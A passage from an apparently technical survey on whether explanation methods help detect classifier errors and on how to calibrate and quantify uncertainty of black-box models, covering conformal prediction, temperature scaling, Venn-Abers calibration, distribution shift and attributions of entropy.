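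These gains are small but real, and they require labels from each site. The study recommends using those labels to adjust thresholds instead. With the NIH threshold, the convolutional network detected 0.8% of edema (fluid in the lungs) cases at Stanford, compared with 42.4% at the NIH, although it still ranked the Stanford cases well. The study examined only one property of the maps, so another, such as disagreement between explanation methods, might do better.

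### Finding the lesion and naming it wrongly

An explanation map can also highlight the diseased area when the classifier misidentifies the disease. In *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*, Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that sort microscope slides of breast tissue into seven types, from normal tissue to invasive cancer. The classifiers divide a slide into thousands of small tiles and give each tile an attention weight, which determines how much that tile contributes to the result. Pathologists often use a map of these weights as an explanation.

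The researchers compared the maps with lesions that experts had outlined. The weights ranked tiles inside the lesion above tiles outside it with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.84, and did so equally well on correctly and incorrectly classified slides. A map that highlights the lesion is therefore not evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

They then gave the classifiers only the tiles inside the lesion. This helped to separate benign from atypical tissue, but it did not help to distinguish atypical lesions from the lesions most similar to them. Most of the difficulty was in naming the lesion. For atypical ductal hyperplasia, which often leads to surgery, the classifiers named the type correctly on only 22% of slides and called 35% benign. Neither the map nor the classifiers' own uncertainty singled out the errors on atypical slides.

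### Weighting reconstruction errors by attributions

An explanation can also be used to modify a separate measure of uncertainty. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) start with a network that compresses its input into a few numbers before making a prediction. They train an additional network, a decoder, to reconstruct the input from those numbers. Inputs that resemble the training data are usually easy to reconstruct, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the input is unlike the data the classifier was trained on.

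Their score, egRUE, gives more weight to errors in features that matter to the prediction:

egRUE = Σ wⱼ · |xⱼ − x̂ⱼ|, where wⱼ = |φⱼ| / Σ |φₖ|.

Here x̂ⱼ is the reconstructed value of feature j and φⱼ is its attribution, calculated with expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients that uses many baselines. In the small classifier, attributions of 2 and 1 give weights of 2/3 and 1/3. If the decoder reconstructs (1, 1) as (0.9, 0.6), the score is 0.2. If the reconstruction is (0.6, 0.9) instead, the score is 0.3, because the larger error is in the more important feature.

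Wang and colleagues tested the score on four medical datasets. For detecting wrong predictions about lung cancer, it had an AUROC of 0.835, compared with 0.814 for entropy, but the results varied between runs by more than this difference. For colorectal cancer, both scored 0.812. With two classes, entropy and confidence rank predictions in the same order, so for colorectal cancer the score, which combines attributions and reconstruction errors, did no better than confidence.

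On retinal images, egRUE scored 0.786 and the next best method 0.757. More than a third of the test images came from a different collection. egRUE separated these unfamiliar images from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.961, compared with 0.674 for entropy. This probably helped it find errors if the classifier made more of them on unfamiliar images.

The attributions contributed a modest share of the benefit. Weighting by attributions raised the correlation between the score and the classifier's loss from 0.589 to 0.688 on the lung cancer data and from 0.395 to 0.439 on retinal images. The method requires the training data and access to the network's internals, so an outside user of a black box couldn't apply it.

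Wang and colleagues also prove, under certain assumptions about the network, that its error always lies between two positive multiples of egRUE. This result is useful only if the two multiples are close together, because in any finite dataset where all errors and scores are above zero, such multiples exist for any score, even one chosen at random.

### Explanations in a language model's own words

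Language models used as classifiers can write an explanation of each answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes how faithful an explanation is from how understandable it is and how well it helps users achieve their aims. A fluent explanation can be persuasive without being faithful, so fluency is poor evidence that the answer is right.

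Faithfulness might be a better signal, since it was associated with correct answers in some of Teofili and colleagues' tests of Claude 4.6. A developer can estimate faithfulness without knowing the true answer, by changing the input and checking whether the model's answer changes as the explanation implies. But because the association depended on the model and the prompt, the developer would need labelled examples to check whether it holds in a new application.

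One could also ask the model for its reasons several times and check whether they stay the same. Stable reasons, like stable labels, can accompany a wrong prediction, since a model that confuses two cameras because of a misleading word may give the same explanation every time. To be useful, this check would have to detect errors better than checking whether the model's answers agree, which requires no explanations.

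### Why the results differ

Attributions helped considerably with the adversarial questions but hardly at all with flagged radiographs. The source of the labels explains only part of this difference. Ye and Durrett's 500 examples came from the same collection as their test questions, whereas the main radiograph test applied one hospital's formula at other hospitals. But even local labels did not help saliency detect wrong flags.

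How much explanations help also depends on how well the model's confidence already identifies errors. Confidence was nearly useless on the adversarial questions, so explanations had a lot of room to improve on it. The forest also received a separate total for each kind of word, while the radiograph formula received only one number for each map. More detailed information gives a detector a better chance of finding a pattern, but the detector also needs more labels to learn it.

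The main results in all these studies concern ranking. Users would have to calibrate even the best detector on labelled examples before reading its score as a probability.

### Showing people confidence or attributions

People might be better than a formula at using explanations to spot wrong predictions, because they have information about the case that the classifier lacks. An explanation helps them spot errors if they follow wrong predictions less often while still following correct ones. Experiments that measure only trust, or how often people follow predictions overall, can't show whether this happens.

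Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people recruited online to predict from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants could then keep their prediction or use a model's instead. Some saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these numbers matched the model's actual accuracy, and they chose equal numbers of cases from five levels of confidence.

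People who saw the model's confidence used its prediction more often when the confidence was above 80%, while people who didn't see it relied on the model about equally at every confidence level. Showing a calibrated probability therefore helped people decide when to trust the model, even when they had to delegate the decision without seeing its prediction.

But the participants' final decisions were no more accurate. On their own, they were right 65% of the time, while the model was right 75% of the time. They were less accurate than the model even where it was unsure, because the same cases were hard for both, so knowing that its advice was doubtful didn't help them much.

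In a second experiment, nine other people saw a bar chart of Shapley values instead of the confidence. Zhang and colleagues had expected an uncertain prediction to produce a chart with no strong contributions, which would prompt people to be careful. But participants relied on the model about equally at all confidence levels, as did people who saw only its prediction, and their decisions were no more accurate. Shapley values are complete, so participants could in principle have worked out the confidence by adding up the bars. Strong bars can also mislead, since large contributions in opposite directions leave a classifier undecided. With only nine people, the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

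Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with 300 people, in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020). Each participant made 50 predictions, either about people's incomes or about whether criminal defendants would reoffend. A third had no help, a third saw a model's prediction, and a third saw both the prediction and a rule that explained it. The rule gave a few facts about the person that were enough to keep the model's prediction the same, whatever the other facts were.

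Participants followed the model more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to recognise its mistakes. The explanations did not significantly change this ability or the accuracy of their decisions. Only 14 of the 200 people who saw the model's predictions were more accurate than the model, and ten of those 14 saw no explanations.

Explanations can improve decisions without helping people spot errors. Zhang and colleagues discuss an experiment by Lai and Tan on detecting deceptive text, in which the model was right 87% of the time and people on their own only 51%. Explanations made people accept the model's predictions more often, whether those predictions were right or wrong. Trusting the model more is enough to raise accuracy in that setting, but it would be harmful with a worse model. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*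 cites a randomised study in which explanations did not protect clinicians from the harm done by a systematically biased model.

### Recent experiments with other kinds of explanation

Newer experiments have tested explanations that might be easier to use than a list of attributions. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested counterfactuals, which describe how an input would have to change for the output to change. A point counterfactual gives one value for each feature, such as a floor area of 100 square metres, while an interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 90 to 110. The researchers asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of a model. One group saw feature-importance scores, another saw point counterfactuals, a third saw interval counterfactuals, and a control group saw no explanation.

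When participants could see the model's prediction, those shown interval counterfactuals made significantly better estimates than the control group, while those shown feature importance or point counterfactuals did not. The differences among the three kinds of explanation were not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that interval counterfactuals are better than feature importance.

Later, the participants had to choose between making their own estimate and using the model's. The interval group chose the model more often than the control group, but this difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features. Röber and colleagues interpret choosing the model as a sign of trust. Since people generally made larger errors on their own, relying more on the model was usually sensible. The experiment did not test whether participants could tell when the model's estimate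 was badly wrong.

Wang and colleagues tested explanations of uncertainty with five medical experts. Each expert saw nine images of blood cells with a classifier's prediction and its uncertainty score. In 12 of the 30 responses to wrong predictions, the expert agreed with the classifier despite seeing the score. The experts then saw which parts of the image had contributed to the uncertainty. Their confidence tended to rise for right predictions and to fall for wrong ones with a high uncertainty score.

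Results were mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty scores, where a warning would have been most useful. In four responses, the expert became more confident in the prediction because the highlighted areas matched their own doubts about the image. The study had only five experts and no comparison group, so it cannot show whether such explanations help.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment on written explanations with 208 people. Participants read eight claims, each with a language model's verdict of true or false, and decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the model was certain or uncertain, and a third read no explanation. Everyone saw the model's certainty as a percentage and could open two documents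 with evidence.

| Group | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |

People used correct verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones in every group, and the differences between groups were not significant. The gap was 39 percentage points with explanations of uncertainty, and 37 both with explanations of the verdict and with no explanations.

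All three groups saw the percentage, so the experiment measured only what explanations add to it. Warren and colleagues calculated the percentage from the entropy of the model's output, and it wasn't a calibrated probability of being right. For example, the model judged one claim false with 31% certainty, but a calibrated probability for the likelier of two verdicts is at least 50%. The percentage still influenced people, who used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty.

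Participants in all three groups reported using the evidence more often than any other source of information, although those who read explanations of uncertainty reported using the explanations almost as much. Of the participants who saw no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. The explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading, even though the documents were the only material on the screen that the model had not written.

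## What does quantify a black box's uncertainty, and what does it require?

The certainty percentages in Warren and colleagues' experiment were not calibrated, but anyone with a few hundred claims known to be true or false could have calibrated them. The user of any black box that reports a probability can do the same by querying it on cases with known labels and comparing the reported probabilities with the labels. This requires no access to the weights or gradients. The labelled cases must come from the population on which the classifier will be used, not from its training data, and new cases must resemble them.

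### Fitting a temperature

To fit the temperature T, one looks for the value that gives the lowest average loss on the labelled cases, where the loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability of the true label. With two classes, the average loss is

L(T) = (1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−mᵢ/T)),

where mᵢ is the log-odds of case i's true label. For the small classifier, that is z if the true label is 1 and −z if it is 0. Brom and Weigang prove that the loss is a convex function of 1/T, so a numerical search cannot get stuck at a value that is only locally the best.

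Suppose a hospital in world B collects labels for 100 patients who have z = 3, and 82 have label 1. The loss is lowest when the corrected confidence equals 0.82, which gives T = 1.98, close to the correct value of 2. But chance could easily have produced 78 or 86 patients with label 1, and T would then have been 2.37 or 1.65. If all 100 had label 1, the loss would keep falling as T approached 0, and the corrected confidence would approach 1.

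A single constant can correct only one shape of error. Platt scaling also adds a constant to the log-odds, and beta calibration fits a more flexible curve. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, tested both on 21 kinds of classifier for two-class tabular data. On average, Platt scaling reduced the loss by 9.8% and beta calibration by 13.7%, but Platt scaling helped in only about half of the cases. Some of the strongest classifiers tended to get worse. This may be partly because the researchers took the calibration examples out of the training data, which left fewer examples to train on. A hospital that calibrates a finished product on its own patients does not have this problem.

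### Counting within bins

Binning requires no assumption about the shape of the error. It divides the range of reported probabilities into intervals and replaces every probability in an interval with the share of labelled cases in that interval whose label is 1. If 164 of 200 labelled patients with a reported probability above 0.9 have the disease, every new patient in that range gets a probability of 0.82.

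Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that, for any classifier and any distribution of cases, the expected calibration error of the new probabilities is on average at most √(K/(2n)), where K is the number of bins and n is the number of labelled cases. With ten bins, the limit is 0.071 for 1,000 labelled cases and 0.022 for 10,000. The drawback is that patients with reported probabilities of 0.91 and 0.99 now get the same number.

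Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas showed in 2020 that guaranteeing calibration without assumptions about the distribution requires coarse outputs, which lose some detail. When a classifier's scores vary continuously, no correction that keeps different scores distinct can guarantee a low calibration error for every distribution. Temperature scaling keeps them distinct, so it cannot provide this guarantee, though it may work very well in practice.

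An example from Angelopoulos and colleagues shows the difficulty. Suppose a measurement X is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 exactly when X lies between 0.25 and 0.75. A classifier that always reports 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. If it reports 0.495 + 0.01X instead, no probability changes by more than 0.005, but each reported value now corresponds to a single value of X, whose label is certain. The exact calibration error therefore jumps from 0 to about 0.5. With two bins that meet at 0.5, the binned error is only 0.0025.

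A hospital can bound the binned error without assumptions. With 1,000 labelled cases, it can be 95% confident that the true binned error is at most 0.077 above the measured one.

### Two probabilities instead of one

Isotonic regression chooses the bins automatically. It fits the labels with a step function that never decreases as the classifier's score rises, and the height of each step is the share of label 1 among the cases on it. With few labelled cases, a step may rest on a handful of patients and be far off. *Venn-Abers Predictors* (2012) introduced a method that makes this problem visible. For each new patient, one

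1. adds her to the labelled cases with the label 0, fits the step function, and reads off her probability p₀;
2. changes her label to 1, fits again, and reads off p₁.

The fit that uses her true label treats her exactly like the labelled patients. If the cases are exchangeable, she is equally likely to be any of the patients on her step, so her chance of having label 1 is the share of patients on that step with label 1. That share is the probability the method reports. As *Calibration of Natural Language Understanding Models with Venn–ABERS Predictors* (2022) points out, one of the two probabilities is therefore calibrated, but nobody can tell which without knowing her label.

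Suppose every labelled patient has the same score as the new one. If 8 of 10 have the disease, p₀ is 8/11 (0.73) and p₁ is 9/11 (0.82). If 82 of 100 do, p₀ is 0.81 and p₁ is 0.82. The gap shrinks as the number of labelled cases grows. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends this property beyond two-class outcomes. *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) interprets the gap as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. But the gap reflects only uncertainty about the calibrated probability for that score, not about the patient's own risk, which may be quite different.

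In Manokhin and Grønhaug's comparison, Venn-Abers prediction reduced the loss the most, by 14.2% on average, and more than doubled the computing time needed for predictions.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction outputs a list of labels instead of a corrected probability. The version that suits a finished classifier, called split conformal prediction, starts with a score for how badly a label fits a case. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives to that label. With n labelled cases and a permitted error rate α, one

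1. computes the score of the true label for each labelled case;
2. sorts the scores and takes the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up;
3. lists, for a new case, every label whose score is no higher than this threshold.

With 999 labelled scans and a target of 90%, k is 900. If the 900th smallest score is 0.85, the list for a new scan contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. If three diagnoses for a scan have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the list contains the first two.

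The proof needs only exchangeability. Adding the score of the new scan's true label to the 999 others gives 1,000 scores. The developer fixed the classifier before anyone collected these scans, so the same formula produces every score, and the scores are exchangeable too. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. If its rank is 900 or lower, at most 899 of the other scores are smaller, so it lies below the 900th smallest of them and the true diagnosis is on the list. At any higher rank, at least 900 of the others are smaller, and the true diagnosis is missing. The probability of coverage is therefore 900/1,000, or exactly 90%.

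In general, coverage without ties is k/(n + 1), which lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). For 999 cases and a 90% target, these limits are 90% and 90.1%. Ties can only raise coverage. The argument fails if the labelled cases are training examples, because the classifier has already adapted to their labels. Their scores are then too low, which makes the lists for new cases too short.

The proof also holds for a bad classifier, but the lists get longer. Suppose again that half the patients are at (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1), so that the score is 0.047 when the small classifier is right and 0.953 when it is wrong. In world A, about 952 of the 999 scores are 0.047, so the threshold, the 900th smallest score, is 0.047 and each list contains only the predicted label. In world B, only about 817 scores are 0.047, so the threshold is 0.953 and every list contains both labels. SHAP gave the same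 attributions in both worlds, but conformal prediction gives different lists because it uses labels.

### Why no method can cover every patient

The 90% is an average over patients and over possible sets of labelled cases. With a particular set of 999, coverage usually lies between 88% and 92%. A doctor would prefer a list that contains the true diagnosis with 90% probability for patients with exactly this patient's measurements. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) credits Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) with proving that no method can provide this guarantee in a useful form without assumptions about the distribution.

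The proof works by adding an extremely rare kind of patient. Suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage at every point for every distribution, and that the measurements vary continuously, so no exact combination ever repeats. Let x be any measurements and y any diagnosis, however implausible. Now suppose a second population is identical except that one patient in a billion has exactly the measurements x and the diagnosis y. In this population, the list at x must contain y with a probability of at least 90%. But a sample of 999 patients almost never includes one of the added patients, so the method would nearly always receive the same data from either population. Because the added patients can be made arbitrarily rare, the list at x must also contain y at least 90% of the time in the original population.

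The same holds for every other diagnosis. With six possible diagnoses, the list for any patient would contain at least 5.4 of them on average. Listing all six for 90% of patients and none for the rest would do equally well and require no data.

Coverage can also be guaranteed within groups chosen in advance. A hospital can compute separate thresholds for children and adults, which gives at least 90% coverage in both groups. Each group needs its own labelled cases. If a group has fewer than nine, a 90% target forces the list to include every label.

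### Accuracy among accepted answers

Many users want a threshold above which they can accept the classifier's label without review, rather than a list or a corrected probability. They might require that at least 99% of the accepted labels be right. In their audit, Brom and Weigang also tested several ways to choose such a threshold for Jev and Laya.

Learn then Test, a method that Angelopoulos and others developed, uses labelled examples to choose a threshold for a target accuracy of 99% on accepted cases. It starts at a high threshold and calculates how probable it would be to see at least as many right answers among the accepted examples if the true accuracy were only 99%. If this probability is 5% or less, it moves to the next lower threshold, and it stops at the first one that fails. The last threshold to pass meets the target with a probability of at least 95%, provided that the labelled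 examples are exchangeable with later cases and that the user fixed the candidate thresholds in advance. A simpler method is to take the lowest threshold at which 99% of the accepted examples are right, but its true accuracy falls short about half the time, because that share is only an estimate and the search stops as soon as it reaches the target.

To check the two rules, Brom and Weigang treated about 2,000 answers with known labels as the full population and drew thousands of calibration samples from it. They counted a rule as failing if its threshold missed the target in clearly more than 5% of the samples. In 190 evaluations, the obvious rule failed 147 times and Learn then Test never failed.

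This reliability requires users to review more answers themselves. With a 99% target in Portuguese, the obvious rule accepted 848 of every 1,000 answers from Jev and missed the target in 39% of samples, while Learn then Test accepted 338 and missed it in 1.4%. Supporting a 95% target also takes at least 59 accepted examples with labels, and a 99% target takes at least 299, even if every accepted example is right.

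Sometimes no threshold meets the target. On LIAR2, a collection of political claims that fact-checkers rated on a six-level scale, Jev was right on only 45% of its 20 most confident answers, and no rule accepted any answers at a target of 90%. Conformal lists contained the right rating for 89% to 91% of the claims, but they averaged 3.9 to 4.6 of the six ratings.

### Reasoning models

A language model that writes out its reasoning before answering can produce too many different responses to score them all. Li, Zhao and Huai (2026), in *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models*, adapt conformal prediction to this case with a method called CoRAP. It samples responses one at a time and keeps those whose tokens (words or parts of words) have a high enough average probability under the model. It stops when it reaches a maximum number of samples, or when the best response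 kept so far passes two further thresholds, one for that average probability and one for the probability of the answer given the reasoning.

CoRAP chooses the three thresholds with Learn then Test. It counts a failure on a labelled example whenever no response in the set has both the right answer and valid reasoning. It keeps only the threshold combinations with strong evidence that the failure rate is at most α, after correcting for testing many combinations. If several remain, it uses the one that gives the smallest sets on average, and if none remains, it abstains. The chosen thresholds have a failure rate of at most α on new questions from the same source, with a probability of at least 1 − ε over the labelled examples, where the user also picks ε.

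Besides the text of the model's answers, Li and colleagues' method requires the model's token probabilities, which a vendor may not reveal, and a check for whether a piece of reasoning is valid. Any bad reasoning that passes this check also counts as valid under the guarantee. The guarantee is also only that the set contains a good response, and it doesn't identify which one.

### When the data change

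All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones, and fairly small changes can break them. Brom and Weigang calibrated Jev's threshold on English requests with a target of 95%, then applied it to the same requests in 51 other locales (languages or regional versions of them). The threshold met the target in only eight. In English, 96.2% of the accepted answers were right, a margin of 1.2 percentage points, and the threshold failed wherever accuracy fell by that much or more. Jev's calibration error was at most 0.030 in every locale, so it would have given no warning of these failures. Ordinary typing errors reduced Jev's accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.2 points on average, but that was enough to break the guarantee in 9 of 12 tests.

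Larger changes can make the stated coverage meaningless. *KMM-CP* (2026) applied conformal prediction to molecules, with coverage targets between 50% and 90%. On BBB-Martins, a dataset about which molecules pass from the blood into the brain, coverage differed from the target by an average of 3.5 percentage points when the researchers split the molecules at random, and by 46 points when the test molecules had different structures from the labelled ones.

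A shift can also make the intervals too wide or the lists too long. In a simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), the new cases came mostly from a region where the outcome was less noisy. Coverage rose from 90% to 94.6%, and the intervals were about 18% wider than necessary.

It is hard to predict how much coverage will fall when the data change. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight classification tasks from one company's supply chain, with labelled cases from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic and new cases from after July 2020. Coverage fell by 0.1 points on one task and by 77.1 on another. Statistical tests flagged a change in the data on all eight tasks, so they did not distinguish the small drops in coverage from the large ones.

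Lee got a better result from an explanation, using the share of total SHAP importance that belonged to the most important feature. Across the eight tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the fall in coverage, probably because a classifier that relies on one feature has little else to predict from when that feature changes. The share therefore gives information about how fragile a guarantee is before any new cases arrive. But the correlation rests on few tasks, and the task that lost only 0.1 points of coverage also had a high share, 42.6%. The correlation was much weaker for random forests (0.30) and neural networks (0.43) than for the gradient-boosted trees of the main study. The share does not give the new coverage either, which Lee measured with labels from after the change.

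Methods that correct for a shift without new labels rely on assumptions instead. One approach gives more weight to labelled cases that resemble the new ones. It works if the relationship between inputs and labels has not changed, but Garg and colleagues' examples showed that unlabelled records cannot confirm this. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) uses the classifier's own predictions in place of the missing labels. Its guarantee depends on a limit to how far the inputs of each class have moved, and its method produces larger prediction sets.

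Collecting new labels is more dependable, but many are needed. In one of Brom and Weigang's simulations, requests on new topics began arriving partway through. With the original threshold, accuracy among accepted answers was below the 95% target in 94% of the later periods of 500 requests. Choosing the threshold again in every period reduced that share to 37% but required about 300 labels per 1,000 requests.

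### Ensembles and Bayesian approximations

Another way to notice unfamiliar cases is to check whether different models disagree about them. An ensemble is a set of models trained on the same task from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. Bayesian methods apply the same idea to a single model by treating its weights as uncertain. The exact calculation is too hard for a large network, so developers draw many plausible sets of weights from an approximation. Monte Carlo dropout, a version that needs less computation, repeats the prediction with random parts of the network switched off each time.

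The usual measure of epistemic uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Suppose two training runs of the small classifier produce z = 2x₁ + x₂ and z = x₁ + 2x₂. At (1, 1) both give 3, so the measure is 0. At (1.5, −1.5) they give 1.5 and −1.5, or probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18. The average prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, and each individual prediction has an entropy of 0.69 bits. The difference of 0.31 bits counts as epistemic. If both models had predicted 0.5, the average would have been the same, but all the uncertainty would have counted as aleatoric.

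Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout require more than query access to a single model. Training an ensemble requires training data and computing power, and Monte Carlo dropout requires control over the network's internals. A user with access to several vendors' models could compare their answers, but the vendors may have trained on much the same data.

Agreement between models doesn't guarantee that their probabilities are accurate. In world B, both versions of the classifier would output 0.953 at (1, 1) but be right only 81.8% of the time. But a developer with an ensemble and labelled cases can use the ensemble's average probabilities, or the disagreement among its models, in the conformal score. The lists then have the usual average coverage, and a well-chosen score makes them longer where the models disagree.

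## Can an uncertainty estimate itself be explained?

An uncertainty estimate is a number computed from an input, just as a probability is, so an explanation method can attribute it to features in the same way. This can reveal features that attributions for the prediction miss. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, give the example of an outcome whose average is X and whose standard deviation is Z. SHAP attributes the predicted average entirely to X, although Z alone determines how far the outcome is likely to fall from the prediction.

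### Attributing entropy

For classifiers, Watson and colleagues attribute the entropy of the reported probabilities,

h(x) = −Σ f(x)_k · log₂ f(x)_k,

where f(x)_k is the probability of class k. They compute Shapley values, defining the value of a set of known features as the average entropy over inputs that share those features. With (0, 0) as the only baseline, the small classifier z = 2x₁ + x₂ has the following entropies in bits. The last two rows show the resulting attributions at (1, 1).

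| | Original | With T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature known | 1 | 1 |
| Only x₁ known | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Only x₂ known | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Both known | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Attribution of x₁ | −0.52 | −0.22 |
| Attribution of x₂ | −0.21 | −0.10 |

Each column correctly explains its own classifier. But the left column describes the real uncertainty about the label only in world A, where the original classifier is calibrated, and the right column does so only in world B, where the original is overconfident.

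The classifier's logarithmic loss, measured here in bits, shows the size of the error most clearly. A calibrated classifier's entropy equals its average loss. In world A, both are 0.28 bits at (1, 1). In world B, the original classifier's entropy is still 0.28 bits, but its average loss is 0.86 bits, because 18% of these patients have label 0 and the loss for each of them is 4.4 bits. According to the explanation, the two features remove about 0.72 bits of uncertainty, but knowing them reduces the loss by only 0.14 bits.

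A related method, LossSHAP, attributes the loss itself and would reveal this discrepancy, but it requires the true labels. Watson and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method works without labels, for example in online advertising, where a shift in the data may be visible a week before the outcomes are known. However, their method's attributions depend on the classifier's own probabilities being right.

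Entropy attributions can also hide conflicting evidence. At (1, −2), the log-odds are 0 and the entropy is 1 bit, as at the baseline. Adding either feature first lowers the entropy by 0.47 bits, and adding the other raises it by the same amount, so both get an attribution of 0. The ordinary log-odds attributions of 2 and −2 explain this case better because they show the conflict.

### Uncertain compared with what?

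One can account for unknown features by averaging the entropy, or by averaging the probabilities first and then taking the entropy. The two methods can give different attributions. Suppose half the patients are at (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1). Every prediction then has an entropy of 0.28 bits. Under the first method, both features get 0 for a patient at (1, 1), because the prediction is no more uncertain than average. Under the second, someone who knows neither feature faces a probability of 0.5 and an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing both features removes 0.72 bits, so each gets −0.36. Watson and colleagues analyse both methods but use the first in their experiments, so their attributions explain why a prediction is more or less uncertain than usual.

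The baseline matters for the same reason. Attributions measured from (0, 0) explain why the entropy at (1, 1) is below 1 bit, but not where the remaining 0.28 bits come from. Explaining those requires a baseline where the classifier is nearly certain, such as (3, 3), where the entropy is only 0.002 bits. Measured from (3, 3), x₁ and x₂ get attributions of 0.16 and 0.11, which account for almost all of the 0.28.

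Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, found that standard methods did badly when applied to entropy without such a baseline. To test each method, they blurred the pixels to which it attributed the most uncertainty and measured how much the entropy fell. The figures are the largest reductions from blurring up to 5% of the image (by information content).

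| Method | Handwritten digits | Detecting smiles |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 2% | 1% |
| SHAP | 32% | not tested |
| Integrated gradients, plain baseline | 51% | 8% |
| Integrated gradients, confident baseline | 87% | 18% |
| The same, with a realistic path | 87% | 32% |

The confident baseline was a realistic image that resembled the original and that the classifier put in the same class with almost no uncertainty. For the bottom row, Perez and colleagues also replaced the straight line from baseline to image with a path through other realistic images. This made no difference for digits but helped considerably with faces, where a straight line passes through pictures unlike any the network was trained on. Both improvements require a generative model, a network that has learned to produce realistic images.

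### The smallest change that makes the model certain

Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, explain uncertainty with a counterfactual instead of a list of scores. Their method, CLUE, looks for the smallest plausible change to an input that would make the model certain. A search over raw pixels could lower the entropy by adding meaningless noise, much as an adversarial attack does. CLUE therefore searches among the inputs that a generative model can produce. It encodes the original input x₀ as a short list of numbers u, decodes u into an input x(u), and uses gradients to minimise

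uncertainty at x(u) + distance between x(u) and x₀.

The distance is the sum of the absolute changes, with a weight that the user can set, and it favours changes to few features.

In the small classifier, the input (0, 0) has the maximum entropy of 1 bit. If we measure distance this way and ignore plausibility, the smallest change that lowers the entropy to 0.28 bits is to move x₁ by 1.5 and leave x₂ alone. Moving x₁ up gives label 1 and moving it down gives label 0, so the counterfactual could equally have either label. With T = 2, x₁ would have to move by 3 to reach the same entropy.

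An input can have several good counterfactuals, even when the labels are the same. *δ-CLUE* (2021) produces a varied set of them within a fixed distance of the original in the generative model's latent space. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) also criticises how much computation the original method needs. The generative model can introduce errors too. Antorán and colleagues found that when it was too simple, just encoding and decoding an uncertain digit made the classifier more confident. The explanation then highlighted details that the generative model could not reproduce, whether or not they had caused the uncertainty.

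Antorán and colleagues tested CLUE with classifiers trained on artificial data from another generative model, which let them calculate the real uncertainty of any input. On images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels, CLUE gave the best trade-off between removing real uncertainty and staying close to the original input. On a dataset with only four features, a method that replaces selected features with their expected values did better.

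They also showed machine-learning students two similar inputs, one on which a model was uncertain and one on which it was certain, and asked whether the model would be certain on a third. Students answered 82% of the questions correctly when CLUE had generated the certain example, 62% when a person had picked it or it was chosen at random, and 53% when it came from a single step along the gradient. There were only ten students per group, but the difference is large. The students predicted the model's uncertainty, not whether its answers were right.

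Antorán and colleagues suggest explaining the prediction when the model is confident and the uncertainty when it is not. An uncertain prediction may depend heavily on arbitrary factors such as the random starting weights, and so may its explanation. The advice is sensible for a developer, but an outside user of a black box can't follow it with their method, CLUE, which needs gradients and training data. Watson and colleagues' method needs only queries and some unlabelled inputs.

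### Predictions with several parts

Some models predict several outputs at once, such as the temperature at each hour of the day. A feature may affect how the outputs depend on each other without affecting the uncertainty of any single output. Suppose a model predicts two labels, each a fair coin flip. If a feature is 0, the flips are independent, and if it is 1, they always match. Each label has 1 bit of entropy either way, so attributing the uncertainty label by label gives the feature an attribution of zero. But the pair has 2 bits of entropy when the flips are independent and 1 bit when they match.

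Koenen and colleagues address this with a hierarchy of three Shapley calculations. The marginal level explains the entropy of each part separately, the sequential level that of each part given the earlier ones, and the joint level that of all parts together. They prove that a feature's sequential attributions add up to its joint attribution. Subtracting the joint attribution from the sum of the marginal ones gives the feature's effect on the dependence between parts. In the coin example, when the feature changes from 0 to 1, its marginal attributions are 0 and 0, its sequential attributions are 0 and −1, and its joint attribution is −1, so it adds 1 bit of dependence. For a classifier with one label, all three levels give the same attributions.

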